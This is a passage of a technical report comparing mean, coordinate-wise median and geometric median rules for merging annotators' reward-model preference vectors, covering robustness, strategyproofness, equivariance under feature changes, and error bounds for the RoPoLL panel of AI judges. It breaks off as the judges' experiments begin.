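# Combining annotators' preference vectors in reward models: the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the choice of feature axes

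## Annotator preference vectors and the ways to combine them

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score, the reward, to a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models to give answers that people like, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The annotators who supply the feedback sometimes disagree, for example about whether an answer should be short or thorough. A developer who wants a single reward model for everybody has to combine their preferences. One way is to describe each annotator by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and merge the vectors with a fixed rule.

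Averaging is the obvious way to combine annotators' preference vectors, but one careless or hostile annotator can move the average anywhere. The median resists this, and there is more than one way to extend it from single numbers to vectors. This report covers the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. The two can give different answers, and only the coordinate-wise median depends on the direction of the axes along which the vectors are written.

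### From comparisons to a reward

Annotators seldom write down scores. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The usual link between such choices and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(y) is the reward of one answer and r(y′) that of the other, then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to this sum if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

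The formula depends only on differences in reward. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of one prompt whose two answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. Both pairs contribute the same loss, so a developer cannot learn from comparisons what the overall level of the rewards should be.

Most reward models consist of a language model with a small linear layer, or head, on top, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The body of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of d numbers. This is the feature map, φ. The head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

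r = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

The feature vector φ(y) usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give its dimension d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. If x is the feature difference φ(y) − φ(y′), the reward gap is θ·x, which is positive when y has the higher reward under θ and negative when y′ does. With φ fixed, finding θ is a logistic regression on feature differences.

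Developers commonly fit one θ to everybody's comparisons at once, which combines the annotators' preferences by a rule that nobody chose. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present a proof that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for every answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by the Borda rule. This old voting method scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. For linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the pooled θ is proportional to a weighted mean of the individual vectors, where an annotator's weight is the average slope of σ at that annotator's verdicts. The slope is 0.25 at a verdict of 0 but only 0.018 at a verdict of 4, so people with strong preferences get less weight. Fitting each annotator separately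 and combining the vectors afterwards at least makes the rule explicit.

### Where annotator vectors come from

The simplest way to get preference vectors is to train a network once, freeze it, and fit a separate head θ to each annotator's comparisons. All the vectors then refer to the same features, so they can be compared. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a matching statistical model, in which each person has a Bradley-Terry model with linear reward weights drawn from an unknown population.

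A few dozen choices are too few to estimate 4,096 weights well. Xu and colleagues, who work with a frozen 4,096-number representation, instead learn a small set of directions that all users share, so each user needs only a short list of weights on those directions. In their tests, LoRe, an earlier method with the same kind of head, predicted 94.6% of the held-out choices of simulated users in the PersonalLLM dataset, against 88.8% for a single shared reward. For real people comparing chatbots on Chatbot Arena, LoRe predicted 81.3% and the shared reward 80.3%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Individual vectors clearly capture disagreement that experimenters have built in, but it is less certain how much they capture from real annotators with 25 labelled pairs each.

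A second approach learns the features and the vectors together. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replaced the last layer of Google's small Gemma model with d outputs and trained them together with one weight vector per rater, using comparisons labelled by rater. For a new person, they froze the features and ran a logistic regression on that person's choices. With ten choices per simulated user, the model predicted about 70% of preferences correctly. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving it unchanged, which suggests that features trained on pooled data can miss what people disagree about. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also write each user's reward as a combination of base reward functions and infer the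 combination from ten responses.

Models can be used in place of annotators. Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as users and fitted a vector to each. Language models that grade answers, known as AI judges, produce vectors more directly. In *RoPoLL* (2026), Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky have each judge on a panel score an answer on four or five attributes, then combine the score vectors by geometric median, where earlier panels took the mean. These vectors hold scores for one answer, whereas an annotator vector holds weights that apply to every answer. The same rules can combine both kinds of vector, but each coordinate of a judge's vector has a name and a meaning, which the outputs of a network's last layer usually lack.

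Much of this work aims at personalisation and keeps the vectors separate. Training a single model to serve everyone requires combining them into one consensus vector. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, takes the coordinate-wise median of the annotators' reward vectors and uses the result to train a language model.

### Three rules

Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the annotator vectors, and write ‖v‖ for the straight-line length of a vector v. Each rule returns the consensus vector z that makes a certain total as small as possible:

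- the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, Σ ‖z − θᵢ‖²;
- the coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of absolute differences, taken over every annotator and every coordinate;
- the geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances, Σ ‖z − θᵢ‖.

The sum of absolute differences splits into a separate sum for each coordinate, and the ordinary median minimises each of those. So one can compute the coordinate-wise median by sorting the annotators' first entries and taking the middle one, then doing the same for each other entry. The sum of Euclidean distances does not split, because each distance combines all the coordinates under one square root. With a single feature, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians are the same.

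In an example with two features, three annotators have the preference vectors (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The first annotator mildly dislikes both features, while each of the others strongly likes one and mildly dislikes the other. One answer has one more unit of each feature than the answer it is compared with, so x = (1, 1).

| Rule | Consensus vector | Verdict on x = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.333, 0.333) | +0.67 |
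| Coordinate-wise median | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Geometric median | (−0.155, −0.155) | −0.31 |

The second and third annotators favour the answer, each with a verdict of +2, and the first opposes it with −2. The mean gives a positive verdict, while both medians give a negative one. The coordinate-wise median equals the first annotator's vector, because −1 is the middle entry in each coordinate.

If a board has a hole at each annotator's position, with a string through every hole, equal weights hanging from the strings and their upper ends knotted together, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median. Each string pulls with the same force, however far away the annotator's position is, and the knot stops where the pulls cancel. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call this "one voter, one vote with a unit force", because the gradient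 of the distance ‖z − θᵢ‖, its direction and rate of steepest increase, always has length one.

Under the mean, an annotator's pull grows in proportion to their distance from the consensus. Under the coordinate-wise median, each annotator pulls with unit strength along each axis on which they differ from the consensus. The total strength is therefore 1 for someone who differs on one feature and √d for someone who differs on all d features, so it depends on how the disagreement lines up with the axes.

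For three points, the unit pulls can cancel only if they are 120° apart. Nam (2013) derives this in *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem in the Light of Convex Analysis*, along with the exception that if the triangle has an angle of 120° or more, that corner is the geometric median. For any number of distinct vectors, an annotator's own vector is the geometric median exactly when the unit pulls of all the others at that point sum to a vector of length at most 1. In the three-annotator example, the pulls at (−1, −1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has length 1.41, so the geometric median lies elsewhere.

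The mean is always a unique minimiser, and the coordinate-wise median is unique if the number of annotators is odd. If the number is even, any value between the two middle entries in a coordinate is a minimiser, and people usually take the midpoint. The geometric median is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line. Nam argues that the distance to a point, measured along a straight path, curves upwards unless the path runs directly towards or away from the point. The total distance can therefore be flat along a path only if every annotator vector lies on the line of that path. Two annotators' vectors always lie on a line, and every point between them is a geometric median. With more annotators and thousands of features, the vectors hardly ever all lie on one line.

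### Computing the geometric median

No general formula gives the geometric median, but a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937 approaches it by repeated averaging:

1. Start at some point that is not an annotator vector, such as the mean.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from the current point to each annotator vector.
3. Give each annotator the weight 1/dᵢ.
4. Move to the weighted mean of the annotator vectors, (Σ θᵢ/dᵢ) / (Σ 1/dᵢ).
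5. Go back to step 2 until the point barely moves.

Step 4 follows from the unit pulls, which cancel when Σ (θᵢ − z)/dᵢ = 0. Solving this for z with the distances held constant gives the weighted mean. The distances change when the point moves, so the calculation has to be repeated. In the example, the mean (0.333, 0.333) lies 1.89 from the first annotator and 2.98 from each of the others, so the weights 1/dᵢ are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.34. The next three points are (0.117, 0.117), (0.011, 0.011) and (−0.049, −0.049). The sum of distances falls from 7.848 at the mean to 7.763, 7.740 and 7.733, and its minimum is 7.727.

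Nam, following a 1972 proof by Harold Kuhn, shows that every move lowers the sum of distances and that the points converge to the geometric median, provided that none of them lands exactly on an annotator vector. If one does, its distance to that vector is zero and the weight is infinite. The coordinate-wise median therefore can't be the starting point in the example, since it is the first annotator's vector. This problem is rare, and *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) cites Kuhn's result that the method works from all but countably many starting points. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) avoids the division by zero by treating any distance below a small threshold as equal to the threshold, which gives a slightly smoothed version of the median. One round takes on the order of n × d operations, or about four million for a thousand annotators and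 4,096 features, so computing time is not a serious reason to prefer one rule over another.

### Breakdown, honesty and equivariance

Three properties come up often in arguments over these rules. The first is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move a rule's output arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and groups* gives the mean's breakdown point as 1/n, so one bad vector is enough. If the second annotator in the example reports (3000, −1) instead of (3, −1), the mean jumps to (999.3, 0.33). The coordinate-wise median does not change, and the geometric median moves only to about (0.15, 1.00).

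Both medians break down only when about half the annotators are corrupt. No rule whose output shifts with the vectors when they all shift together can do better. *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) gives the exact maximum for n annotators as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is two out of three in the example. Some papers, including *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), instead count the largest corrupt share that does not cause breakdown, which is one out of three here. Both measures approach one half as n grows.

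A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain by the distance between the consensus vector and the annotator's true preference vector, which the annotator wants to be as small as possible. They call a rule α-strategyproof if the distance after an honest report is never more than 1 + α times the distance after the best lie. Plain strategyproofness is the case α = 0. The mean is far from strategyproof. If the second annotator reports (11, −5) and the others are honest, the mean becomes (3, −1), exactly what the second annotator wanted.

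The last property is equivariance. A rule is equivariant under a transformation if transforming its inputs transforms its output in the same way. For a rotation R (reflections included) and a rule A, this means

A(Rθ₁, …, Rθₙ) = R A(θ₁, …, θₙ).

"Invariant" means that the output does not change at all, but writers often swap it with "equivariant". El-Mhamdi and colleagues, for example, call the geometric median "invariant" under rotations, though they prove that it rotates with its inputs.

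The difference between equivariance and invariance matters for rewards. Suppose a developer describes the same answers along rotated axes, so that every feature list φ becomes Rφ and every annotator vector θ becomes Rθ. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so (Rθ)·(Rφ) = θ·φ and each annotator gives every answer the same reward as before. An equivariant rule returns the old consensus vector rotated by R, so its rewards are invariant too. A consensus vector that did not rotate with the axes would in general assign different rewards. In the example, an eighth of a turn takes the geometric median from (−0.155, −0.155) to (0, −0.219) and the feature difference from (1, 1) to (0, 1.414). The reward difference is −0.31 both times.

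A rule is affine equivariant if it is equivariant under every shift and every invertible linear transformation, including stretching one axis or changing the angle between axes. The mean is affine equivariant. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) notes that the geometric median, which it calls the spatial median, is equivariant under rotations but not affine equivariant. The coordinate-wise median is not equivariant even under rotations, so rotating the axes can reverse the combined preference even when every annotator's preferences stay the same.

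If the features are length, politeness and accuracy, there is little reason to rotate the axes. There is more reason to if the features are the 4,096 outputs of a network, because a second training run might have produced the same predictions from differently oriented features. It might also have scaled or skewed the features differently, and the geometric median does not protect against those changes. It is therefore an open question whether equivariance under rotations is a good reason to combine annotators by geometric median, or whether it removes only one of several arbitrary choices while giving up things the coordinate-wise median or a plain vote does better.

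## What rotating or rescaling the features does to each median

The geometric median is equivariant under rotations, shifts and uniform scaling, which multiplies every coordinate by the same factor. It is not equivariant under stretches, which can multiply each coordinate by a different factor. The coordinate-wise median is equivariant under shifts and stretches but not under rotations. Each median therefore depends on some choices about how to describe the features, and in the three-annotator example such a choice can reverse either median's result.

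### How weights change when features change

Suppose a developer replaces every feature list φ with Aφ, where the matrix A stands for an invertible linear change. To keep every annotator's rewards the same, the developer must also replace each annotator vector θ with A⁻ᵀθ. Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A: the matrix that undoes A, flipped across its diagonal. The two changes cancel in the inner product:

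(A⁻ᵀθ)·(Aφ) = θᵀA⁻¹Aφ = θ·φ.

If the feature differences in the data span all d dimensions, no other weights give the same verdicts.

Under this rule, stretching a feature by some factor divides its weight by the same factor. A developer who measures length in hundreds of words instead of tens gets feature values ten times smaller and needs a weight ten times larger. For a rotation R, the inverse is the transpose, so R⁻ᵀ = R and the weights rotate exactly as the features do. Only maps that preserve all lengths and angles transform weights and features identically, because A⁻ᵀ = A means AᵀA = I.

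A shear, which changes the angle between axes, has a less obvious effect. Say φ₁ counts the claims in an answer that come with a source, and φ₂ counts all its claims. A developer might prefer to count sourced and unsourced claims, and so replace φ₂ with φ₂ − φ₁. Since

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)φ₁ + θ₂(φ₂ − φ₁),

the weights become (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂). The weight on sourced claims changes although their count does not, because an extra sourced claim used to raise both counts and now raises only one.

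The same rule applies to other models with a linear last layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a converse for classifiers that turn inner products into probabilities. If the vectors are spread widely enough, two such models with identical probabilities must have features related by a matrix and class weights related by its inverse transpose, apart from a shift common to all the class weights. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) derives the same relation. Reward models that give each user weights on shared directions, such as the one in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), can be rescaled in the same way, since doubling one direction and halving every user's weight on it changes no reward.

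*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) points out that invertible changes to the features can preserve predictions without preserving the geometry of the feature space, whereas rotations preserve both. Each annotator's rewards depend only on the inner products between their preference vector and the features, but the geometric median also depends on the distances between annotators' vectors.

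### The geometric median under rotation and stretching

Let R be a rotation, c a positive number and b a fixed vector, and replace every annotator vector θᵢ with cRθᵢ + b. For any point z,

Σ ‖(cRz + b) − (cRθᵢ + b)‖ = c Σ ‖R(z − θᵢ)‖ = c Σ ‖z − θᵢ‖.

The shift b cancels, and R drops out because rotations preserve lengths. Every point in the space has the form cRz + b for exactly one z, so if z* had the smallest sum of distances before the transformation, cRz* + b has the smallest sum after it. The geometric median is therefore equivariant under rotations, shifts and uniform scaling. When all the vectors lie on one line and the minimum is a whole segment, the segment and its midpoint move in the same way. *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods* (2023) states the result for shifts and all orthogonal matrices, which are the rotations and reflections.

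The proof fails for a stretch because a stretch lengthens some differences more than others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a small example with three vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart around zero. Their unit pulls cancel at zero, so zero is the geometric median. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of 1.155 leaves zero in place but tilts two of the pulls. The three pulls then add up to a force of 0.106 along the horizontal axis, so the geometric median moves away from zero.

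The same three vectors show that no other linear change works either. Suppose the geometric median is equivariant under A. Then the geometric median of Aθ₁, Aθ₂ and Aθ₃ is still zero, so the unit vectors in their directions sum to zero. Aθ₁, Aθ₂ and Aθ₃ also sum to zero, because the original vectors do. When three vectors in a plane are not all parallel, only one set of weights, up to scale, makes them sum to zero, so Aθ₁, Aθ₂ and Aθ₃ must have equal lengths. A turns the circle of unit vectors into an ellipse. We can rotate the original three vectors together until Aθ₁ is as far as possible from the ellipse's centre. Aθ₂ and Aθ₃ must then be equally far away, but an ellipse that is not a circle has only two farthest points, so the ellipse must be a circle. The same argument holds in every plane, so A multiplies all lengths by the same factor and is a rotation combined with uniform scaling.

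### The coordinate-wise median under rotation and stretching

Suppose the number of annotators is odd. Applying an increasing function f to t₁, …, tₙ preserves their order, so the middle entry m becomes f(m). The coordinate-wise median is therefore equivariant under any increasing transformation of a single coordinate, including shifts and stretches. For an even number of annotators, this holds only for linear functions, because a curved one does not take the midpoint of two entries to the midpoint of their transformed values. In both cases, the coordinate-wise median is also equivariant under reversing the sign of a coordinate and reordering the coordinates.

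Linear changes of the features can't produce nonlinear transformations of the weights, but such transformations could matter if annotators rated each feature's importance on a scale with arbitrary spacing. Cubing the first weights in the three-annotator example turns −1, 3 and −1 into −1, 27 and −1. The median stays at −1. The mean goes from 0.33 to 8.33, whose cube root is 2.03 rather than 0.33.

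The coordinate-wise median is not equivariant under rotations that mix coordinates, because the median of a sum is not in general the sum of the medians. In the example, the first weights −1, 3, −1 have median −1, and so do the second weights −1, −1, 3. The annotators' sums are −2, 2 and 2, with median 2. A similar example exists for every linear change that mixes coordinates. If a new coordinate is aθ₁ + bθ₂ with a and b both nonzero, the annotator vectors (−1/a, −1/b), (3/a, −1/b) and (−1/a, 3/b) give a median of 2, where equivariance would require −2. The coordinate-wise median is therefore equivariant only under stretches along the axes, sign changes, reorderings and their combinations.

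NASA's map animation *United States Median Center of Population, 1880-2000 (WMS)* shows a coordinate-wise median. The centre is where a north-south line and an east-west line cross, each dividing the population in half. In 2000 it was in Daviess County, Indiana. Halving lines running northeast and northwest would generally cross somewhere else. In *Computing the Oja Median in R*, Fischer, Mosler and colleagues (2016) rotate a set of points about a fixed point and plot the coordinate-wise median as the points move. It doesn't follow a circle the way an equivariant median would.

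### The three-annotator example under four descriptions

The annotator vectors are (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the coordinate-wise median in the given axes is (−1, −1). An eighth of a turn takes a vector (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), so the three vectors become

(0, −1.414), (2.828, 1.414) and (−2.828, 1.414).

In the rotated coordinates, the coordinate-wise median is (0, 1.414). Rotating it back gives (1, 1), which changes the score of the feature difference x = (1, 1) from −2 to +2. The table also includes two other descriptions of the features and a second feature difference, (0, 1). Each consensus vector is computed using the named description, then converted back to the original coordinates.

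| Description | Rule | Consensus vector | Verdict on (1, 1) | Verdict on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | Coordinate-wise median | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| As given | Geometric median | (−0.155, −0.155) | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Axes turned by 45° | Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Axes turned by 45° | Geometric median | (−0.155, −0.155) | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| First weight ten times larger | Coordinate-wise median | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
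| First weight ten times larger | Geometric median | (−0.886, 0.788) | −0.10 | +0.79 |
| φ₂ replaced with φ₂ − φ₁ | Coordinate-wise median | (3, −1) | +2 | −1 |
| φ₂ replaced with φ₂ − φ₁ | Geometric median | (1.309, −0.155) | +1.15 | −0.15 |

The mean is (0.333, 0.333) under all four.

The coordinate-wise median returns +2 in the rotated axes because one of them points along x. Each annotator's entry on that axis is their verdict on x divided by √2, so the median picks the middle verdict, which is positive because two of the three annotators favour the answer. In the given axes, the median follows the majority on each feature separately, and those majorities conflict with the majority on the answer.

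As the axes turn from 0° to 45°, the coordinate-wise median moves along an arc from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). At an angle α in this range, it gives x a score of 2(sin 2α − cos 2α), which is negative below 22.5° and positive above. Between 45° and 90° the score takes the same values in reverse order. The answer therefore gets a positive score in exactly half of all orientations, so a developer who picked the axes at random would be equally likely to get a positive or a negative score.

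One remedy, from Grübel (1996) in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*, is to average the coordinate-wise medians over all rotations and reflections, which makes the result equivariant under them. In the example this average is (0, 0), a consensus vector with no preference between any two answers. It still depends on units, and moves to (−0.873, 0.873) when the first weight is ten times larger. Chen and Nason (2020), in *A new method for computing the projection median, its influence curve*, call this average the projection median. They approximate it with random directions because integrating over all directions takes too much computation even in ten dimensions.

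In the given axes, each coordinate of the geometric median is 1 − 2/√3, or about −0.155. This point is the median because the unit vectors from it towards the three annotators' vectors sum to zero. The first points straight down the diagonal. The other two point up at 60° on either side of the diagonal, so each contributes half a unit up the diagonal and their sideways components cancel.

With the first weight ten times larger, the annotator vectors are (−10, −1), (30, −1) and (−10, 3), and the geometric median is (−8.855, 0.788). The pulls there are (−0.539, −0.842), (0.999, −0.046) and (−0.460, 0.888), which cancel up to rounding. The second annotator is now so far away along the first axis that nearly all of that annotator's unit pull is on the first weight. The second weight therefore depends almost entirely on the other two annotators, whose values are −1 and 3, and it is close to their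 midpoint, 1. The verdict on (0, 1) becomes positive, although it is negative for two of the three annotators.

The verdict on (0, 1) changes sign once the first weight is multiplied by about 1.33, so a factor of ten is more than enough. At a factor of 100, the consensus vector is (−0.988, 0.977) when converted back to the original units, and it approaches (−1, 1) as the factor grows. Shrinking the first weight instead moves the consensus towards (1, −1). A developer who could choose the units freely would have considerable influence over the geometric median, just as choosing the axes gives influence over the coordinate-wise median.

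Replacing φ₂ with φ₂ − φ₁ reverses the sign of the reward difference for (1, 1) under both rules. If the features are the claim counts described above, (1, 1) is one extra sourced claim. Under either median, that claim lowers the reward when the developer counts sourced claims and all claims, but raises it when the developer counts sourced and unsourced claims.

### Rotations and stretches generate every invertible linear change

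Any rule that is equivariant under rotations and stretches is also equivariant under shears and every other invertible linear change, because each of these changes is a combination of rotations and a stretch.

To see why, let A be any invertible matrix. The matrix AᵀA is symmetric, so by a standard theorem of linear algebra there are d perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_d whose directions it does not change: AᵀAvᵢ = sᵢ²vᵢ. The numbers sᵢ² are positive because they equal ‖Avᵢ‖². For two different vectors in the list,

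(Avᵢ)·(Avⱼ) = vᵢ·(AᵀAvⱼ) = sⱼ²(vᵢ·vⱼ) = 0,

so A takes these perpendicular vectors to perpendicular vectors of lengths s₁, …, s_d. Three steps do the same job:

1. Rotate the space so that v₁, …, v_d lie along the coordinate axes.
2. Stretch the axes by s₁, …, s_d.
3. Rotate the axes to the directions of Av₁, …, Av_d.

The singular value decomposition is A = UDVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are rotations and D is a stretch. For example, replacing φ₂ with φ₂ − φ₁ is the same as turning anticlockwise by 31.7°, stretching by 1.618 along the first axis and 0.618 along the second, and then turning clockwise by 58.3°. These steps take the feature difference (1, 1) to (0.325, 1.376), then (0.526, 0.851), then (1, 0). The weights go through the same two turns with the reciprocal stretch between them, since A⁻ᵀ = UD⁻¹Vᵀ.

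Now suppose that a rule M is equivariant under rotations and under stretches. Writing M(Aθ) for its output when A transforms every annotator vector,

M(UDVᵀθ) = U M(DVᵀθ) = UD M(Vᵀθ) = UDVᵀ M(θ).

So M is equivariant under A. If it is also equivariant under shifts, it is affine equivariant, like the mean. Some medians are affine equivariant too, including the Tukey and Oja medians, which Fischer and colleagues describe, and a modified geometric median in *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019).

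Dividing each weight by its standard deviation across annotators, taking the geometric median and multiplying back makes the result independent of the features' units. The argument also shows that this rule loses the geometric median's equivariance under rotations. In the three-annotator example, both weights have the same standard deviation, so the rule still gives −0.31 on x = (1, 1). After the change to φ₂ − φ₁, the two standard deviations are again equal, but the rule gives +1.15, so it is not affine equivariant. Since it is equivariant under stretches, it cannot also be equivariant under rotations.

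## The case for the geometric median: outliers across several features at once

Four properties favor the geometric median. It has a breakdown point of one half, it needs no tuning, it measures distance over all features jointly, and its result always lies inside the convex hull of the annotator vectors, the region they enclose. Acharya and colleagues, who combine the scores of AI judges, cite the first three as their reasons for preferring it to two other robust rules, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median.

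The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the vectors, those farthest from the average, and averages the rest. The right share depends on how many annotators are corrupt, which the developer rarely knows, so trimming may keep corrupt vectors or discard honest ones. Neither median requires choosing a share, and both have a breakdown point of one half. The geometric median's only advantages over the coordinate-wise median are therefore that it measures distance across all features jointly and always lies within the convex hull of the annotators' vectors.

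### Unanimous preferences and the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. For three vectors it is a triangle. The geometric median lies in the hull because every step of Weiszfeld's method moves to such an average, and a step that starts at the geometric median stays there. This argument doesn't apply when the geometric median is itself an annotator vector, but every annotator vector is already in the hull.

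If the consensus vector is z = Σ wᵢθᵢ, its verdict on a feature difference x is

z·x = Σ wᵢ(θᵢ·x).

The consensus verdict is a weighted average of the annotators' verdicts, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the consensus vector also scores it higher.

The coordinate-wise median can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Suppose three annotators have the vectors (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1), so each strongly likes one feature and slightly dislikes the other two. If one answer has one more unit of every feature than another, the difference is x = (1, 1, 1), and all three annotators score the first answer 0.8 higher. The middle entry in every coordinate is −0.1, so the coordinate-wise median is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which scores the first answer 0.3 lower. The geometric median is the centre of the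 triangle formed by the three vectors, (0.267, 0.267, 0.267), which scores the first answer 0.8 higher.

This can't happen with two features. We can make both entries of x nonnegative by reversing the signs of features where necessary. If the number of annotators is odd, more than half have a first weight no higher than the median's, and more than half have a second weight no higher than the median's. These two majorities must share at least one annotator, whose verdict on x is therefore no higher than the consensus verdict. By the same argument, some annotator's verdict is no lower. With three features, the three majorities need not have an annotator in common. In the example, each annotator is in the majority on only two features.

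The reversal can be larger with more features. For example, ten annotators might each have a weight of 1 on a different one of ten features and −0.1 on the other nine. All of them would score an answer with one more unit of every feature 0.1 higher, but the coordinate-wise median would score it 1 lower, because the median weight on every feature is −0.1.

The geometric median stays in the hull of the annotators' vectors under any invertible linear change of features, because such a change turns a weighted average of vectors into the same weighted average of the transformed vectors. New units can move the geometric median within the hull, as in the three-annotator example, but they can't make it reverse a unanimous preference. If training leaves the scale and slant of the features undetermined, the hull property is therefore a stronger argument for the geometric median than equivariance under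 rotations.

However, the mean lies in the hull as well, and the protection covers only complete unanimity. One dissenter can be enough to lose it. Suppose eleven annotators have these vectors:

- five have (20, 1);
- five have (−20, 1);
- one has (0, −1).

Ten of the eleven annotators mildly like the second feature but disagree strongly about the first. The eleventh dislikes the second feature. At the eleventh annotator's vector, the unit vectors pointing toward the other ten have horizontal components that cancel and vertical components that add up to 0.995. Because this sum is less than 1, the eleventh annotator's vector is the geometric median. It gives x = (0, 1) a score of −1, although the other ten annotators' vectors all give it +1. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 1), which also gives x a score of +1.

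The joint distance causes the problem here, because the ten annotators are so far from the consensus on the first feature that hardly any of their unit pull acts on the second.

### How far a minority can move each median

The breakdown point puts no number on how far a corrupt minority can move the consensus. A lemma by the statistician Stanislav Minsker, which Acharya and colleagues use, gives a limit. Suppose that all but a share α of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point, where α is below one half. The geometric median then lies within C·r of that point, where

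C = (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α).

The proof uses the unit pulls. Suppose the geometric median were more than C·r from the point. Seen from there, the ball of radius r around the point would fit into a narrow cone, so everyone in the ball would pull in nearly the same direction. C is chosen so that each of them would pull towards the centre of the ball with a force of more than α/(1 − α). Their share is at least 1 − α, so their combined pull towards the centre would be more than α, while the total force from the others is at most α. The forces would not cancel, so the geometric median can't be there.

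A similar guarantee holds for the coordinate-wise median. Let m be this median, with all vectors measured from the centre of the ball. In each coordinate, at least half the annotators have entries at least as far out as m's, on the same side. At most a share α of all annotators have vectors outside the ball, so at least a share ½ − α have vectors inside it and entries that far out. Squaring the entries and summing over all coordinates gives (½ − α)‖m‖² ≤ (1 − α)r². The coordinate-wise median is therefore within r√(2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)) of the centre.

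| Share outside the ball | Geometric median within | Coordinate-wise median within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 r | 1.50 r |
| 25% | 1.06 r | 1.73 r |
| 40% | 1.34 r | 2.45 r |
| 49% | 3.61 r | 7.14 r |

The geometric median's guarantee is better by a factor of √(2/(1 − α)), which is between 1.4 and 2 for any number of features. Using joint distance therefore helps against a minority of outliers, but only by a constant factor. Neither guarantee is much use when the honest annotators are far apart, because r is then large.

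### The RoPoLL model and its error bound

Acharya and colleagues analyse RoPoLL, their panel of AI judges, with Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model. With probability 1 − αᵢ, judge i reports the correct scores plus noise that averages to zero. With probability αᵢ, the judge's scores come from any distribution. The average of the αᵢ, α, must be below one half because a corrupt majority could imitate any result.

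Under this model, the expected error of the mean is

(1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y*),

where N is the number of judges, y* the vector of correct scores and μᵢ the average of judge i's corrupt scores. Nothing limits μᵢ, so nothing limits the error, however many judges there are.

For the geometric median, they combine Minsker's lemma with an estimate of how widely honest scores scatter. If σ measures the noise and d is the number of attributes, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−Nβ²/2) the error is at most

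(1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) · σ(C₁√d + √(8 log(2(1 − α)/β))).

The constant C₁ is about 3.6, and β is a safety margin that the analyst can choose between 0 and ½ − α. The formula's main advantage is that it does not include the values of the corrupt scores.

The guarantee is uninformative for a panel of three. With five attributes, noise of one point, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the bound is about 13.5 points, but two score vectors on a scale from 0 to 4 can't be more than 8.9 apart. Even this bound is guaranteed with a probability of only 6%. The authors did not try to make the constants small, and they acknowledge that a version for correlated judges is not useful for panels of three. The bound describes how the error depends on noise, dimension and corruption, but does not predict its size.

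They also prove that no rule can guarantee an average error below a constant times σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)). The second term stays the same however many judges or attributes there are, whereas the corresponding term in the geometric median's bound is proportional to √d. Acharya and colleagues attribute this gap to computing time, because the Tukey median achieves the smaller term but is too slow to compute when d is large. The gap is at most a factor of 2.2 for five attributes but would be a factor of 64 for 4,096 features.

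Acharya and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching in the term σ√(d/N), but the bound for the geometric median has no term that shrinks as judges are added. In the workshop version of the paper, they note that an earlier theorem with such a term was incorrect.

### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

For their experiments, Acharya and colleagues had 13 openly available language models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, score answers from three benchmarks:

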